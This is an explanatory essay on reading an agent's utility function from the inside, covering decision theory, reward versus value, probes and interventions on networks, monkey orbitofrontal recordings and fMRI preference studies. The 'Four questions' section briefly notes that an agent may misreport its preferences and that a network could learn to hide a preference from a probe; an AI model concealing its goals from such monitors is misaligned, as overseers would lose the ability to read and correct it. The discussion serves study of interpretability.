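# Reading an agent's utility function from the inside: brain recording, introspection and reverse engineering

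## What a utility function is and what it means to read one from the inside

A utility function describes what an agent wants by assigning a number to each outcome. The agent may be a person, an animal or a computer program, and it prefers outcomes with higher numbers. When outcomes are uncertain, it prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility, which is the average of the outcomes' numbers weighted by their probabilities. Economists use utility functions to model consumers, philosophers use them to explain what makes a choice rational, and computer scientists use them to design and analyse artificial agents.

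An observer usually infers an agent's utility function from its choices, but this method has known weaknesses. First, choices depend on what the agent believes as well as what it wants. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) gives the example of a shopper who takes a can of anchovies off the shelf. The shopper may want anchovies, or may want tuna and think the can contains it. Second, de Font-Reaulx adds, people care about many things they never get to choose between. He would rather not have a scorpion in his bedroom, for example, but he has never made a choice that shows it. Third, quite different utility functions can fit the same behaviour.

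So one might look at the agent's internal states instead. Neuroscientists have recorded from brains, psychologists have asked people about their preferences and reasons, and AI researchers have questioned language models and reverse-engineered neural networks. Such an attempt produces a reading, which is a statement of what an agent wants derived from its internal states or its own report rather than from its choices alone.

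### Three holidays and a gamble

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of a traveller who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. Any three numbers represent this ranking if preferred cities get higher numbers, so 0, 1 and 2 work as well as 0, 1 and 1,000. Numbers that represent only the order of preferences are called ordinal utilities. They exist for any finite set of options if the agent can compare every pair and its preferences do not run in a circle.

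Ordinal utilities are no use for gambles, though. A coin flip between outcomes numbered 2 and 4 averages 3, and one between outcomes numbered 0 and 5 averages 2.5, so the first looks better. Changing the 5 to a 10 keeps the outcomes in the same order but raises the second average to 5, which makes the second gamble look better.

Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, got round this by using gambles as the measuring instrument. Offer the traveller either Bangkok for certain or a lottery ticket that pays out Cardiff with some probability and Amsterdam otherwise. If Cardiff is nearly certain, the traveller takes the ticket; if it is very unlikely, the traveller takes Bangkok. Somewhere in between the two offers are equally good. Suppose that point is a 3/4 chance of Cardiff. Put Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, and the utility of Bangkok follows:

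u(Bangkok) = 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4

The 0 and the 1 were arbitrary. If we assign 1 to Amsterdam and 5 to Cardiff instead, the same indifference gives Bangkok 1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 5 = 4. Each number on the new scale is four times the old one plus one, and both scales rank the traveller's options in the same order. For example, an even chance of Cardiff or Amsterdam scores 0.5 against Bangkok's 0.75 on the old scale, and 3 against 4 on the new one. The traveller chooses Bangkok either way. More generally, according to the theorem in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, an agent whose preferences over lotteries satisfy certain axioms has a utility function that is unique up to a positive scale factor and an added constant, which is also how Celsius and Fahrenheit are related.

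A change of scale preserves the relative size of the gaps, so the step from Amsterdam to Bangkok is three times the step from Bangkok to Cardiff on both scales. The zero point can change, so the numbers can't show that one holiday is "twice as good" as another. They also can't be compared between people, because two travellers may have identical numbers even though one loves Cardiff and the other finds it only the least bad option.

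This limits what a reading could deliver. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare utilities to words, because a figure such as 4.3 gets its meaning only from the preferences it stands for. Imagine a sensor inside the traveller that shows 10 for Amsterdam, 25 for Bangkok and 30 for Cardiff. Those figures are 10 plus 20 times the utilities on the 0-to-1 scale, so the sensor gives a perfect reading. If it had shown 10, 15 and 30, it would have captured only the traveller's ranking, because those figures put the traveller's indifference at a 1/4 chance of Cardiff instead of 3/4.

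### Reward, value and goals

Three other notions are similar to utility, and anyone looking inside an agent is liable to mistake one of them for utility.

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error, using reward. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) defines reward as the immediate feedback signal that the environment provides to the agent. The essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that a program trained this way does not necessarily want reward. Utilities express how good outcomes are relative to each other, whereas reward strengthens some of the network's computations during training. A robot rewarded for picking up litter may develop litter-seeking habits but have no interest in the reward signal.

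Other researchers find that too strong. They argue that a program that understands its situation well would collect the most reward by aiming at reward, so training should tend to favour such programs. Another essay, *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, takes a middle position based on timing. Learning happens when reward differs from what the agent expected. A child discovers early on that sweets predict a certain reward, and comes to want sweets. Years later the child learns that certain signals in the brain predict the same reward, but by then the reward is already expected, so the child need not come to want the signals. On this account, an agent may or may not come to want reward, and one would have to examine it to find out.

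Another, more mundane reason not to equate the two is that designers often add rewards as hints along the way, and these hints can go wrong. Abel and Ho imagine a runner who wants to finish a marathon in under four hours and rewards herself each day for beating the previous day's time. Unless she also penalizes herself for slower days, she earns the most reward by repeatedly slowing down and improving, which isn't what she wanted.

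In reinforcement learning, value is the total reward an agent can expect from some point onward, usually with later rewards discounted. Suppose a maze gives a reward of 10 at the exit and nothing elsewhere, and each step of delay multiplies the reward by 0.9. A position two steps from the exit then has a value of 8.1 and a position one step away has a value of 9, though neither gives any reward itself. Value therefore depends on both which outcomes are rewarded and a forecast of how to reach them.

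De Font-Reaulx gives the human version. Miriam gets a flu vaccine. On his formula, the value of being vaccinated is whatever it is worth in itself plus the difference it makes to the prospects of other outcomes. To put made-up numbers on it: let having the flu count as −100 and not having it as 0, and let the vaccine cut the risk from 15% to 5%. Being vaccinated is then worth −5 − (−15) = 10, even if Miriam cares nothing for vaccines as such. Were she already immune, it would be worth 0. Someone who found that 10 in her head and concluded that she likes being vaccinated would have mistaken a means for an end. (*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) is a mathematical study of what happens when an AI agent makes this mistake about a person.)

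De Font-Reaulx equates value, in this broad sense, with utility. That seems fair for roughly described outcomes such as "vaccinated", since people have preferences about them. But value and utility differ once an outcome's description includes everything that follows from it. Then there is nothing left to forecast, and utility measures only how good the whole is.

A goal is a target. According to Abel and Ho, goals differ from habits and idle desires in that they steer behaviour rationally and combine with new knowledge. The classic test is to make a rewarding outcome stop being rewarding, for example by moving the water in a maze. A rat that soon stops running to the old spot was pursuing a goal, while one that keeps running there was acting from habit. But a goal by itself is coarser than a utility function. If the traveller's goal were simply to get to Cardiff, the utilities would be 0,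 0 and 1, and the traveller would give up a guaranteed trip to Bangkok for a one-in-a-thousand chance of Cardiff. Real agents mostly make trade-offs, and describing those requires knowing the utility of the middle option.

### A summary of choices, or a state of the agent

Economists and philosophers hold two views about what the 3/4 describes, which Dietrich and List (2016) contrast in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*. Behaviourists think preferences and utilities only redescribe what people do. Mentalists think they are real features of the agent that explain its behaviour, much as electrons explain a trail in a cloud chamber.

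The behaviourists Dietrich and List have in mind are the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, who argued in 2008 for what they called mindless economics. They hold that only choices count as evidence and that two theories that predict the same choices are the same theory. Dietrich and List reply that this conflates a claim about evidence with a claim about what exists. An economist could use only choice data and still hold that choices reveal something beyond themselves, as the phrase "revealed preference" suggests.

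Dietrich and List argue that preferences are real because the best theories of choice all contain something that plays the role of a preference. In other sciences, people accept the things their best theories refer to unless they have independent reasons to doubt the theory, and economics should do the same. A behaviourist can still object that a function in the economist's model need not be anything in the agent's mind. Dietrich and List answer that playing the motivating role is a large part of being a preference. That may well be right, but this sense of "real" gives little help in reading a utility function from the inside, because a state can play a role without having a particular location.

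Amartya Sen's example of a polite dinner guest, which Dietrich and List borrow, better shows that the dispute has practical consequences. At home, the man takes a large apple over a smaller one. As a guest, offered a large, a medium and a small apple, he takes the medium one. If the large apple is gone, he takes the small one. No ranking of the apples fits these choices, because he picks medium over small in one case and small over medium in the other. He may be following a rule of politeness, he may want his hosts to think well of him, or his preferences may depend on the setting as well as the apple. These hypotheses all fit the choices so far, but they differ on what he would say if he answered truthfully and on what he would do elsewhere. Dietrich and List would therefore admit verbal reports as evidence, along with data from neuroscience where they help.

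If the behaviourists are right, an internal measurement can at best predict choices quickly, and it is wrong whenever it conflicts with them. But if the mentalists are right, the measurement could correct a conclusion drawn from choices, as when the shopper really wanted tuna.

Mentalism could be true even if reading a utility function from the inside were difficult or impossible. Dietrich and List reject the idea that brain science could replace talk of beliefs and desires. We can explain why a cat comes into the kitchen by saying that it wants food and believes there is food there. An explanation in terms of its neurons would be hopelessly long, and would need rewriting if the food moved to the living room. Very different physical patterns may also amount to the same preference. Anyone who tries to find a preference by recording from a brain or examining the inside of a network therefore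 relies on the further assumption that it takes a form compact and stable enough to find.

A fitted utility is a utility function that an observer estimates from an agent's choices, whether or not anything inside the agent corresponds to it. A represented utility is a quantity inside the agent that stands for how good outcomes are and that the agent uses in choosing. An agent can have one without the other. For example, a program that looks up its answers in a long list of option pairs ("Bangkok or a 60% ticket: take Bangkok") could match the traveller's choices perfectly without storing the number 3/4 anywhere. Researchers dispute whether brains contain represented utilities.

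de Font-Reaulx, in a set of slides, describes something close to a represented utility when he defines basic value as a quantity "that causally regulates motivation in proportion to its magnitude". *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* likewise treats desires as working parts of the algorithm. In the kind of program that essay discusses, the learned value function is a separate data structure, and a programmer can at least point to it in memory, if not interpret it. The same essay warns that learned desires need not be consistent. One plan may look attractive when the agent thinks about it in one way and unattractive in another. There would be something to read in such an agent, but the readings would not add up to a single utility function.

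### How one reads an internal state

There are three ways to read a utility function from the inside. Recording means measuring activity in a brain while its owner considers or chooses among options, and looking for a signal that tracks how much the owner values them. Self-report means asking the agent to examine its own utility function and describe it. Reverse engineering means working out how a system's parts compute its choices. Researchers mostly use it on artificial neural networks, because they can inspect every part of a network, copy it, alter the copy and run it again, which they can't do with a monkey's brain.

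An artificial network consists of many simple units, each of which holds a number that changes with the input. The numbers for a given input are the network's activations. They correspond to the firing of neurons at a given moment, except that the researcher can see all of them without noise.

Thousands of activations are hard to interpret by eye, so researchers train a probe, a simple model that predicts some quantity from them. The most common kind multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. Training adjusts the weights until the sums are close to known values, such as fitted utilities. The same method works on brain recordings, where it is usually called decoding. A probe with enough weights can match almost any set of values. Two weights and a constant can reproduce nearly any three numbers, for example, so a perfect fit to three holidays would be no evidence that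 the activations encode utility. Researchers therefore have to test the probe on outcomes that were not used in training.

Even a probe that passes such a test may be reading something that plays no part in the agent's choice. In a toy network, for example, unit A might hold 1 for Amsterdam, 4 for Bangkok and 5 for Cardiff, while unit B always holds double: 2, 8 and 10. A probe on either unit recovers the utilities exactly. But if the part of the network that makes the choice is connected only to A, then A causes the choice and B merely correlates with preference. Observation alone can't show which unit causes the choice, because the two always change together.

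An intervention tests a reading by changing an internal state and checking whether behaviour changes as the reading predicts. Setting B to 12 when the network considers Amsterdam makes a probe on B rank Amsterdam first, but the network still chooses Cardiff. Setting A to 6 instead makes the network choose Amsterdam. The equivalent in a brain is stimulating or silencing cells, which is much cruder.

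The intervention should change behaviour in the specific way that was predicted, since damage almost anywhere will change behaviour somehow. If A carries utility, raising its figure for Bangkok from 4 to 4.5 should move the point of indifference from a 3/4 to a 7/8 chance of Cardiff. If the intervention only made the network choose at random, it would show that A affects the choice, but not what A represents.

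### Four questions

These distinctions come down to four questions that one can put to any attempt to read what an agent wants.

A reading can be checked against ground truth, an independent record of what the agent wants. For people and animals, that record is nearly always further choices, so the check is subject to the same weaknesses as any evidence from choices. Artificial agents allow a better check, because their developers can train a known preference into them and then see whether the reading recovers it. Even so, the dispute over reward shows that what the agent came to want may differ from what the developers rewarded.

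Only an intervention can settle whether the state that was read drives the choices, which is the question units A and B illustrate. The same question applies to self-report. A person or a language model may state a preference correctly by inferring it from its own past choices, or from what agents of its kind tend to like, without the statement having any link to the state that drives the choices.

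A reading may not hold in new situations. A probe trained on holidays might have picked up price or how familiar the place is, which can correlate with preference until the options change. Miriam's 10 for vaccination is accurate, but it becomes useless if she turns out to be immune, because vaccination is a means of avoiding disease. A reading of ends should therefore hold in more situations than a reading of means.

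A method for reading a utility function may fail when the agent gains from being misread. A dinner guest who takes a small apple to be polite will also say, if asked, that he likes small apples best. Most experiments avoid this problem by studying subjects with nothing to hide, so their results don't show how well the method would work on a subject with a motive to mislead. Self-report is the most vulnerable because the agent controls what it says. Internal measurements are harder to fake, but a network trained to keep a probe's output low might learn to represent the same preference in a form that the probe misses.

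## Neurons that track value in monkeys choosing between juices

The most direct way to look for a utility function represented in the brain is to record from single neurons while an animal chooses. Monkeys and fruit juice suit this well because a monkey will make several hundred choices in a session and the experimenter can vary the amount of juice drop by drop. *Neurons in Orbitofrontal Cortex Encode Economic Value* (Padoa-Schioppa and Assad, 2006) set the pattern for later work. Padoa-Schioppa and Assad recorded from the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes, while monkeys chose between two drinks.

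### One juice priced in drops of another

On each trial, two sets of coloured squares appeared on a screen, one on each side. The colour showed the kind of juice, and the number of squares showed the amount. The monkey chose an offer by moving its eyes to it, and then received that juice.

Juice A is the one the monkey prefers when the amounts are equal, and juice B is the other. The monkey chooses one drop of A over one drop of B, but if the experimenter keeps adding drops of B, the monkey eventually switches to it. In one session with water and Kool-Aid, the monkey was indifferent between one drop of A and four drops of B.

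Monkeys waver near the balance point, so researchers fit a curve to the choices. Shi (2021), in *Causal Function and Bias Correlation of the Orbitofrontal Cortex in Economic Choices*, uses a formula that comes down to this:

probability of choosing B = Φ(a₀ + a₁ × ln(drops of B ÷ drops of A))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts any number into a probability and 0 into one half. The constants a₀ and a₁ come from the fit, and a larger a₁ means a sharper switch. Suppose a monkey has the made-up values a₀ = −5.545 and a₁ = 4. When the alternative is one drop of A, it almost never chooses two drops of B, but it chooses three drops about one time in eight and six drops about 95% of the time. It is indifferent when the bracket equals 0, so ln(drops of B ÷ drops of A) = 5.545 ÷ 4 = 1.386, which means four drops of B for each drop of A.

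Every offer now has a value in units of B. Two drops of A are worth 8, for example, and six drops of B are worth 6.

This step assumes that value grows in proportion to the amount, which the choices don't establish. If the monkey's utility were the square root of these figures, one drop of A and four drops of B would both have a utility of 2, and the monkey would still be indifferent between them. It would also rank every other pair of offers as before. As with the traveller's cities, choices without gambles give only a ranking. So the 4 is an exchange rate between the two juices, and it doesn't measure how quickly extra drops of either juice lose value.

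### What the cells tracked

Padoa-Schioppa and Assad recorded 931 cells, and the firing of 505 (54%) varied with what was on offer. Fewer than 5% of cells varied with the side on which a juice appeared or the direction of the eye movement, so most of these signals were not plans to look left or right.

The researchers then compared each cell's firing with quantities computed from the exchange rate, and found three kinds of response. Offer value cells follow the value of one particular juice, whether or not the monkey takes it. Chosen value cells follow the value of whatever the monkey takes. Chosen juice cells show only which juice it takes. At a rate of 4 to 1, the quantities look like this:

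| Offer | Usual choice | Offer value of A | Offer value of B | Chosen value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 drop of A, 2 of B | A | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 drop of A, 6 of B | B | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 drops of A, 6 of B | A | 8 | 6 | 8 |
| 2 drops of A, 10 of B | B | 8 | 10 | 10 |

The chosen value cells are the most suggestive because they fire at about the same rate for one drop of A as for four drops of B, even though the two options differ in colour, taste and volume. Results like this support the common-currency hypothesis that the brain converts different goods into amounts on a single scale and picks the larger.

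If a good has its own place on such a scale, that place should not depend on what else is available. Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2007), in *The representation of economic value in the orbitofrontal cortex is invariant*, tested this with three juices, which they offered in pairs and in mixed order. Cells that tracked juice B responded to it in the same way whether the alternative was A or C. Padoa-Schioppa and Assad call this menu invariance. It would explain why preferences are usually transitive, since an agent that gives each option one fixed value can't have circular preferences. Harvard Gazette's *Transitivity, the orbitofrontal cortex, and neuroeconomics* (2007) gives the example of a diner who prefers lobster to steak and steak to salmon, and who therefore ought to prefer lobster to salmon.

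However, an offer value cell adjusts its firing to the range of values in the session, which is called range adaptation. For example, a cell might go from 5 to 25 spikes per second as the value of its juice goes from 0 to 4. In a session where the value goes up to 8, the cell still goes from 5 to 25, so 15 spikes per second means a value of 2 in the first session and 4 in the second. According to *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions*, changing the range doesn't change the monkey's preferences, so some later stage of the decision must correct for the adaptation.

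### Stimulating the cells

Recordings alone can't show whether these cells drive the choice or only correlate with it. Shi reports two experiments that used electric current to try to determine which is true. The experiments, run with Sébastien Ballesta, Katherine Conen and Padoa-Schioppa, were first published in 2020.

The cells for juice A and the cells for juice B lie side by side, and an electrode excites both. Researchers therefore can't use an electrode to excite only the cells for A and see whether the monkey takes A more often.

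In the first experiment, the monkeys saw the two offers one after the other, for half a second each, and the researchers applied a strong current (100 microamperes or more) during one of them. Current during either offer pushed choices towards the other one. The current seems to have disrupted the valuation of whichever juice was on the screen. Current during the second offer also made choices more erratic, perhaps because that is when the monkey compares the two. The effects faded at weaker currents. The experiment shows that the region matters to choosing, but it is weak evidence that the cells represent value.

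The second experiment was much more specific, and it used range adaptation to get round the mixing of the cells. Suppose A's value runs from 0 to 12 in a session and B's from 0 to 8, in units of B. A weak current adds the same number of spikes to both groups of cells, say 5% of their firing range. But 5% of A's range is 0.6 and 5% of B's is 0.4, so the current should add more value to A. The monkey was indifferent between one drop of A and four of B. With the current on, the new balance point x should satisfy

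4 + 0.6 = x + 0.4

which gives 4.2 drops of B instead of 4. If B has the wider range, the same current should favour B.

The researchers ran 97 sessions with two monkeys, applying a 50-microampere current for one second in about half the trials, while both offers were on the screen. As predicted, the shift in the exchange rate correlated with the difference between the ranges. The correlation across sessions was 0.53 in one monkey and 0.29 in the other, so the difference between the ranges accounted for only about 28% and 8% of the variation in the shift.

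The checks make the result more convincing. In 33 cases the researchers ran two sessions in a row with the same juices and electrode position, changing only the amounts on offer. The shift still followed the ranges, so neither the juices nor the electrode's position can explain it. The current didn't make choices more erratic, and the monkeys responded faster, as they normally do when the juice they choose is worth more.

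Linking this result to the offer value cells still requires an inference, because the current reached every kind of cell near the electrode. Shi argues that only offer value cells adapt separately to the range of their own juice. Chosen juice cells don't adapt to the range of values, and chosen value cells adapt to the larger of the two ranges, so exciting either kind should not produce a shift that depends on the difference between the ranges. The same region also seems to be involved in comparing values. Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa (2022), in *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, found that weak stimulation could disrupt the comparison without altering the offer values.

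Experiments on rodents, most of which silenced the orbitofrontal cortex, have given less consistent results. Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2018), in *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, found that silencing the inner part of the region in rats did not affect their choices between goods. They had earlier found the same for the outer part. The silencing worked, since it disrupted the same rats' behaviour in a different task. But when Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020), in *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, silenced the outer part in mice choosing between juices, the exchange rate changed erratically and choices became more variable. Gore, Hernandez and colleagues (2023), in *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making*, likewise found that rats needed the region for an economic task, along with a connected area deeper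 in the brain. Differences in the species, the tasks or the exact areas silenced might explain the conflict.

### The case against values in the brain

In *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex* (2021), the neuroscientists Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv argue that the brain does not, by default, represent value in a common currency and use it to choose. They allow that it can compute values when it has to, but they deny that monkeys must be comparing values just because they choose as if they were. They cite the economist Milton Friedman's example of a good billiards player, who makes shots as if he knew geometry but need not know any.

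Their first worry is circularity. Researchers can measure how much a monkey values a drop of juice only through its choices, and those choices also reflect other things, such as a habit of repeating the last response or where the animal is looking. Value could be defined to include these influences, so that an apple is worth less just after an orange, but if it can depend on recent history in whatever way fits the choices, it explains nothing that the history and the choices didn't already explain.

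A harder version of the problem would remain even if someone found cells whose firing matched preference perfectly. To show that the cells encode value rather than preference, one would need a case where the two differ and the cells follow value. But nobody could recognise such a case without a measure of value that is independent of preference. Hayden and Niv call this "the neuroeconomic relativity problem".

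They also doubt that the signals represent value. A good offer attracts attention, arouses the animal and makes it move more vigorously, so a cell that tracks any of these will correlate with value. Even a cell that only identifies the option might correlate with value by chance. Three options can be ranked by firing rate in six ways. If a cell's rates were random, one of the six rankings would match the order of value and another would reverse it, so a third of such cells would look like value cells. This objection is stronger against experiments with a handful of fixed options than against Padoa-Schioppa and Assad's, where the firing had to follow changing amounts of two juices.

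Many recordings also suggest that cells encode a comparison between options rather than the value of each one. In a 1999 experiment by Léon Tremblay and Wolfram Schultz, which Hayden and Niv cite, cells responded weakly to an option when the alternative was better and strongly to the same option when the alternative was worse. Setogawa, Mizuhiki and colleagues (2019), in *Neurons in the monkey orbitofrontal cortex mediate reward value computation and decision-making*, showed monkeys two options in turn. When the second appeared, many cells encoded the difference in value between them. Hayden and Niv point out that such a difference results from a comparison, so it can't be what the brain compares.

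An animal could also choose by a heuristic, a shortcut that doesn't add up the value of each option. A person looking for an apartment can compare prices first, take the cheaper one if the difference is clear, and otherwise compare neighbourhoods. Such rules reproduce many of the quirks of human choice, and some psychologists hold that people construct their preferences only when someone asks for them. A heuristic can also produce something that looks like value. Hayden and Niv give the example of a bee swarm choosing a new home. Potential sites differ in about 20 respects, but a scout checks only three or four of these respects, and badly, before it returns to advertise the site. The strength of its advertisement correlates with the site's quality, although no bee has calculated that quality.

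The other possibility is that the brain learns what to do without learning what each option is worth. Some reinforcement learning programs do this by adjusting the probabilities of actions, known as the policy, and making an action more likely when its result is better than expected. Suppose four actions yield 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. Such a program may end up with weights of 0, 0, 1 and 0. It chooses perfectly, since no action yields more than 3 drops, but nobody could recover the amounts from its weights. The third and fourth actions have different weights although they yield the same amount, and the first and second have the same weight although the second yields more.

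People sometimes choose as if they had learned in this way. In an experiment by Palminteri and colleagues that Hayden and Niv describe, people learned which of two options brought rewards more often, and separately which of two others brought punishments less often. When they later had to choose between the worse of the rewarding options and the better of the punishing ones, they tended to choose the punishing one. This makes sense if they had learned which option to pick in each pair, but not if they had learned the options' values.

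Hayden and Niv propose a test they would find convincing. An animal sees a new combination of two pictures that each promise 0.1 millilitres of juice. If the cells represent value, they should respond as they do to a single picture that promises 0.2 millilitres. The evidence would be stronger if the response also stayed the same when the experimenter changed the animal's preference without changing the juice's worth, for example through repeated exposure. When they wrote, Hayden and Niv knew of no one who had done the two-picture test.

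### What the defenders can answer

The stimulation experiments are the most important of the already published evidence for values, but Hayden and Niv don't discuss them. Attention or arousal might explain why a cell's firing correlates with value, but it is much harder to see why exciting cells involved in attention should shift the exchange rate towards whichever juice has the wider range.

The defenders can also answer the objection that the signals are relative. Hayden and Niv acknowledge that menu invariance is evidence against relative signals, but say that most findings support them. They include range adaptation among those findings, reading it as a sign that cells encode relative preference. But Shi notes that offer value cells adapt to the range of their own juice. If a cell for juice B encoded how B compares with juice A, widening the range of A should change the cell's responses.

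Experiments with bundles come close to the adding-up test that Hayden and Niv want. Wolfram Schultz and his colleagues offered monkeys combinations of two juices, such as a little blackcurrant with a lot of grape. An indifference curve connects all the combinations that an animal likes equally. According to Schultz's *Orbitofrontal cortex neurons*, the responses of the recorded cells matched the curves derived from the monkeys' choices, so different but equally liked bundles produced similar firing. Cells that only identified each bundle wouldn't be expected to show this pattern. But equal firing for equally liked bundles doesn't show that the firing for two rewards is the sum of the firing for each.

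Choices and value signals diverged in one experiment. *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices* compares the same monkeys' choices when they saw two juices together and when they saw them one after the other. In the second condition, they favoured the juice they already preferred even more strongly. Shi's analysis found that the offer value cells had not changed in a way that would explain this, and that the bias arose later, after the comparison. The monkeys' values therefore seem to have stayed the same while their choices changed. A sceptic could reply that this assumes the cells carry the values, and I think the relativity problem survives in that form. Still, a theory that locates a bias at a particular stage of the decision is more informative than the claim that the monkey wanted what it chose.

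Researchers do not yet know where the offer values come from. The brain's taste area was a natural candidate, and *Neuronal activity in the gustatory cortex during economic choice* (2024) reports recordings from it in monkeys choosing between juices. Cells there represented the flavour, amount and value of the juice the monkey chose. The values of the separate offers, which the comparison needs, may therefore arise in the orbitofrontal cortex itself or somewhere else.

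More recent work has refined the theories without ending the dispute. *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology*, from 2025, treats the value theory as one of several competing accounts of what the orbitofrontal cortex does. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice*, from 2026, builds a model around the three kinds of cell. It accepts that the stimulation experiments established that the region influences choice, but leaves open how the work is divided between it and neighbouring regions. A working model shows only that a brain could choose this way. Shi describes a more informative simulation from 2017, in which Song and colleagues trained a general-purpose network on a similar choice task. Units of all three kinds appeared in the network without being built in.

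The two sides may disagree less about monkeys and juice than their titles suggest. Hayden and Niv accept that an animal might need to compute values when two options are close, and the juice task consists largely of close choices between amounts that keep changing. The evidence that monkeys represent values in that task is fairly good, but it doesn't settle whether they do so when choosing between a drink and an escape route. In a statement from WashU Medicine, Padoa-Schioppa made the much broader claim that the same circuit underlies all choices based on preference, which experiments with a few juices can't support by themselves.

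### Reading the exchange rate from the cells

If one accepts the value theory, the chosen value cells are the best ones for reading the monkey's exchange rate from its brain. If such a cell adds 8 spikes per second for each drop of A that the monkey takes and 2 for each drop of B, one drop of A is worth four of B. The offer value cells are less useful, even though they are more likely to cause the choice. Each group scales its firing to the range of amounts offered of its own juice, so the number of spikes per drop depends largely on the biggest amount in the session. Comparing cells for A with cells for B would therefore mostly show which amounts the experimenter had offered.

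The ratio of 8 to 2 doesn't itself require finding the balance point, but the researchers identified the chosen value cells by matching their firing to values computed from the monkey's choices. The monkey's behaviour therefore serves both to calibrate the reading and to check it.

The calibration also stops holding when the juices change. Xie and Padoa-Schioppa (2016), in *Neuronal Remapping and Circuit Persistence in Economic Decisions*, had monkeys choose between one pair of juices and then between a different pair. Cells that had tracked the value of a juice in the first pair remained offer value cells, but came to track a juice in the second. What a cell tracks can depend as much on the task as on the goods. In *Neuronal evidence for good-based economic decisions under variable action costs*, where the options also differed in the cost of the action needed to get them, some of the 786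 recorded cells attached values to a particular juice and others to the high-cost or low-cost option. Anyone who wanted to learn from these cells what a monkey would give up for a new drink would have to offer it the drink, watch it choose, and calibrate the cells again.

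## Predicting human choices from brain scans

Researchers can rarely put electrodes into a healthy person's brain, so most attempts to read human preferences from the brain use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI). It is safe and covers the whole brain, but it combines the signals of cells that researchers could record separately in the monkey experiments. Models trained on scans predict people's choices better than chance, but in two experiments, people's own ratings predicted their choices much better than the scans did.

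### What a scanner measures

When neurons in one part of the brain become more active, more oxygen-rich blood flows there. Oxygen-rich and oxygen-poor blood have different magnetic properties, and the scanner detects the difference. The signal is slow, peaking about six seconds after its cause. It is also coarse, because the scanner gives only one number for each small block of the brain, called a voxel. In a typical study, a voxel is a cube about 3 mm wide that holds hundreds of thousands of neurons, and the scanner measures it every two or three seconds.

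Neighbouring cells can track different things, as the cells for juice A and juice B did in the monkeys. If a voxel simply added up the two groups, offers worth 4 and 6 would give the same signal as offers worth 8 and 2. The signal would reflect the total value of the offers but not which one was better. Experimenters can avoid this problem by showing one item at a time.

To predict choices, researchers record a person's response to many items, find out which ones the person chooses, and train a probe on the two sets of data. A common type is logistic regression, which turns the probe's weighted sum into a probability:

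probability of yes = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−s), where s = w₀ + w₁ × (signal in region 1) + w₂ × (signal in region 2)

With made-up weights of 0, 0.3 and 0.2, an item that raises both signals one standard deviation above average gives s = 0.5 and a 62% probability of yes. The prediction is yes whenever the probability is above 50%, and researchers score the predictor on trials they left out of training.

The score means little unless it is compared with what guessing would achieve. If people say yes 40% of the time, a predictor that always says no is right 60% of the time without using any brain data. Researchers therefore often discard "no" trials until the two answers are equally common, which brings the chance level down to 50%.

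### Predicting choices when nobody is choosing

Economists sometimes need to know what people would choose when there are no choices to observe. For example, people don't buy shares of a clean river, and those who say in a survey that they would pay for one don't have to hand over the money. In *Neural Activity Reveals Preferences Without Choices*, Smith, Bernheim, Camerer and Rangel (2014) recorded people's brain responses to items while they weren't making decisions, and tested whether those responses could predict what they would choose if given the opportunity.

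The predictor had to work on items and groups of people that were absent from its training data. Predicting choices among new items requires the link between brain activity and choice to hold across items, while predicting new people's choices requires it to hold across brains. Smith and colleagues concluded that their predictions were accurate enough to show that the approach is feasible, which is a much weaker claim than saying it could replace choice data.

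The method still needs choices to train on, as did reading the monkeys' exchange rate. Its advantage is that those choices need not involve the item of interest. But the less that item resembles the training items, the less reason there is to trust the prediction. The link between brain activity and choice might be the same for two familiar products but quite different for a river.

### Milkshakes that people like equally

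A brain signal that represents utility should depend on how much a person likes an option, whatever the option is made of. Seak, Volkmann and colleagues tested this in *Single-Dimensional Human Brain Signals for Two-Dimensional Economic Choice Options* (2021), a human version of Schultz's experiments with bundles of juice. They used pairs of milkshakes, in which one shake was mostly double cream with no added sugar and the other was skimmed milk with sugar.

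Before the scan, each of the 24 participants made 504 choices between bundles. The researchers started with 2, 5 or 8 millilitres of the sugary shake alone and found bundles including the creamy shake that the person liked just as much. Someone might like 5 ml of the sugary shake as much as a bundle of 3.5 ml of it and 1 ml of the creamy one. This produced 15 bundles for each person, with five equally liked bundles at each of three levels of preference.

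In the scanner, participants saw each bundle 24 times, as a pair of bars showing the two amounts. A signal that follows utility should rise from one level to the next but stay the same across the five bundles within a level. Seak and colleagues found this pattern in the striatum (a structure deep in the brain), the midbrain, and the middle part of the orbitofrontal cortex.

They also compared bundles where the preferred one contained less of one of the shakes. A region that tracked only cream or only sugar would respond less to the preferred bundle in some of these comparisons. The striatum and the orbitofrontal cortex still responded more to the preferred bundle when it came from the top level. The midbrain showed a similar tendency, but it was not statistically significant.

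The evidence that these regions don't respond to a bundle's contents is weaker than the evidence that they respond to preference. The researchers found no significant differences in these regions between equally liked bundles, but noise can hide real differences. They also looked specifically for places where the signal varied between preference levels but not within them. Some other regions, mostly in the cortex, did respond differently to equally liked bundles, but the researchers didn't explore them further.

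The signal might also represent surprise rather than value. If the three levels have values of 1, 2 and 3 and a participant expects the average, the surprises are −1, 0 and +1, which rise in the same steps. When Seak and colleagues simulated a participant whose expectations changed gradually with experience, surprise and value had a correlation of about 0.93, so their experiment couldn't separate the two. Showing someone only top-level bundles for a whole day would distinguish them, because the bundles would still be valuable but no longer surprising.

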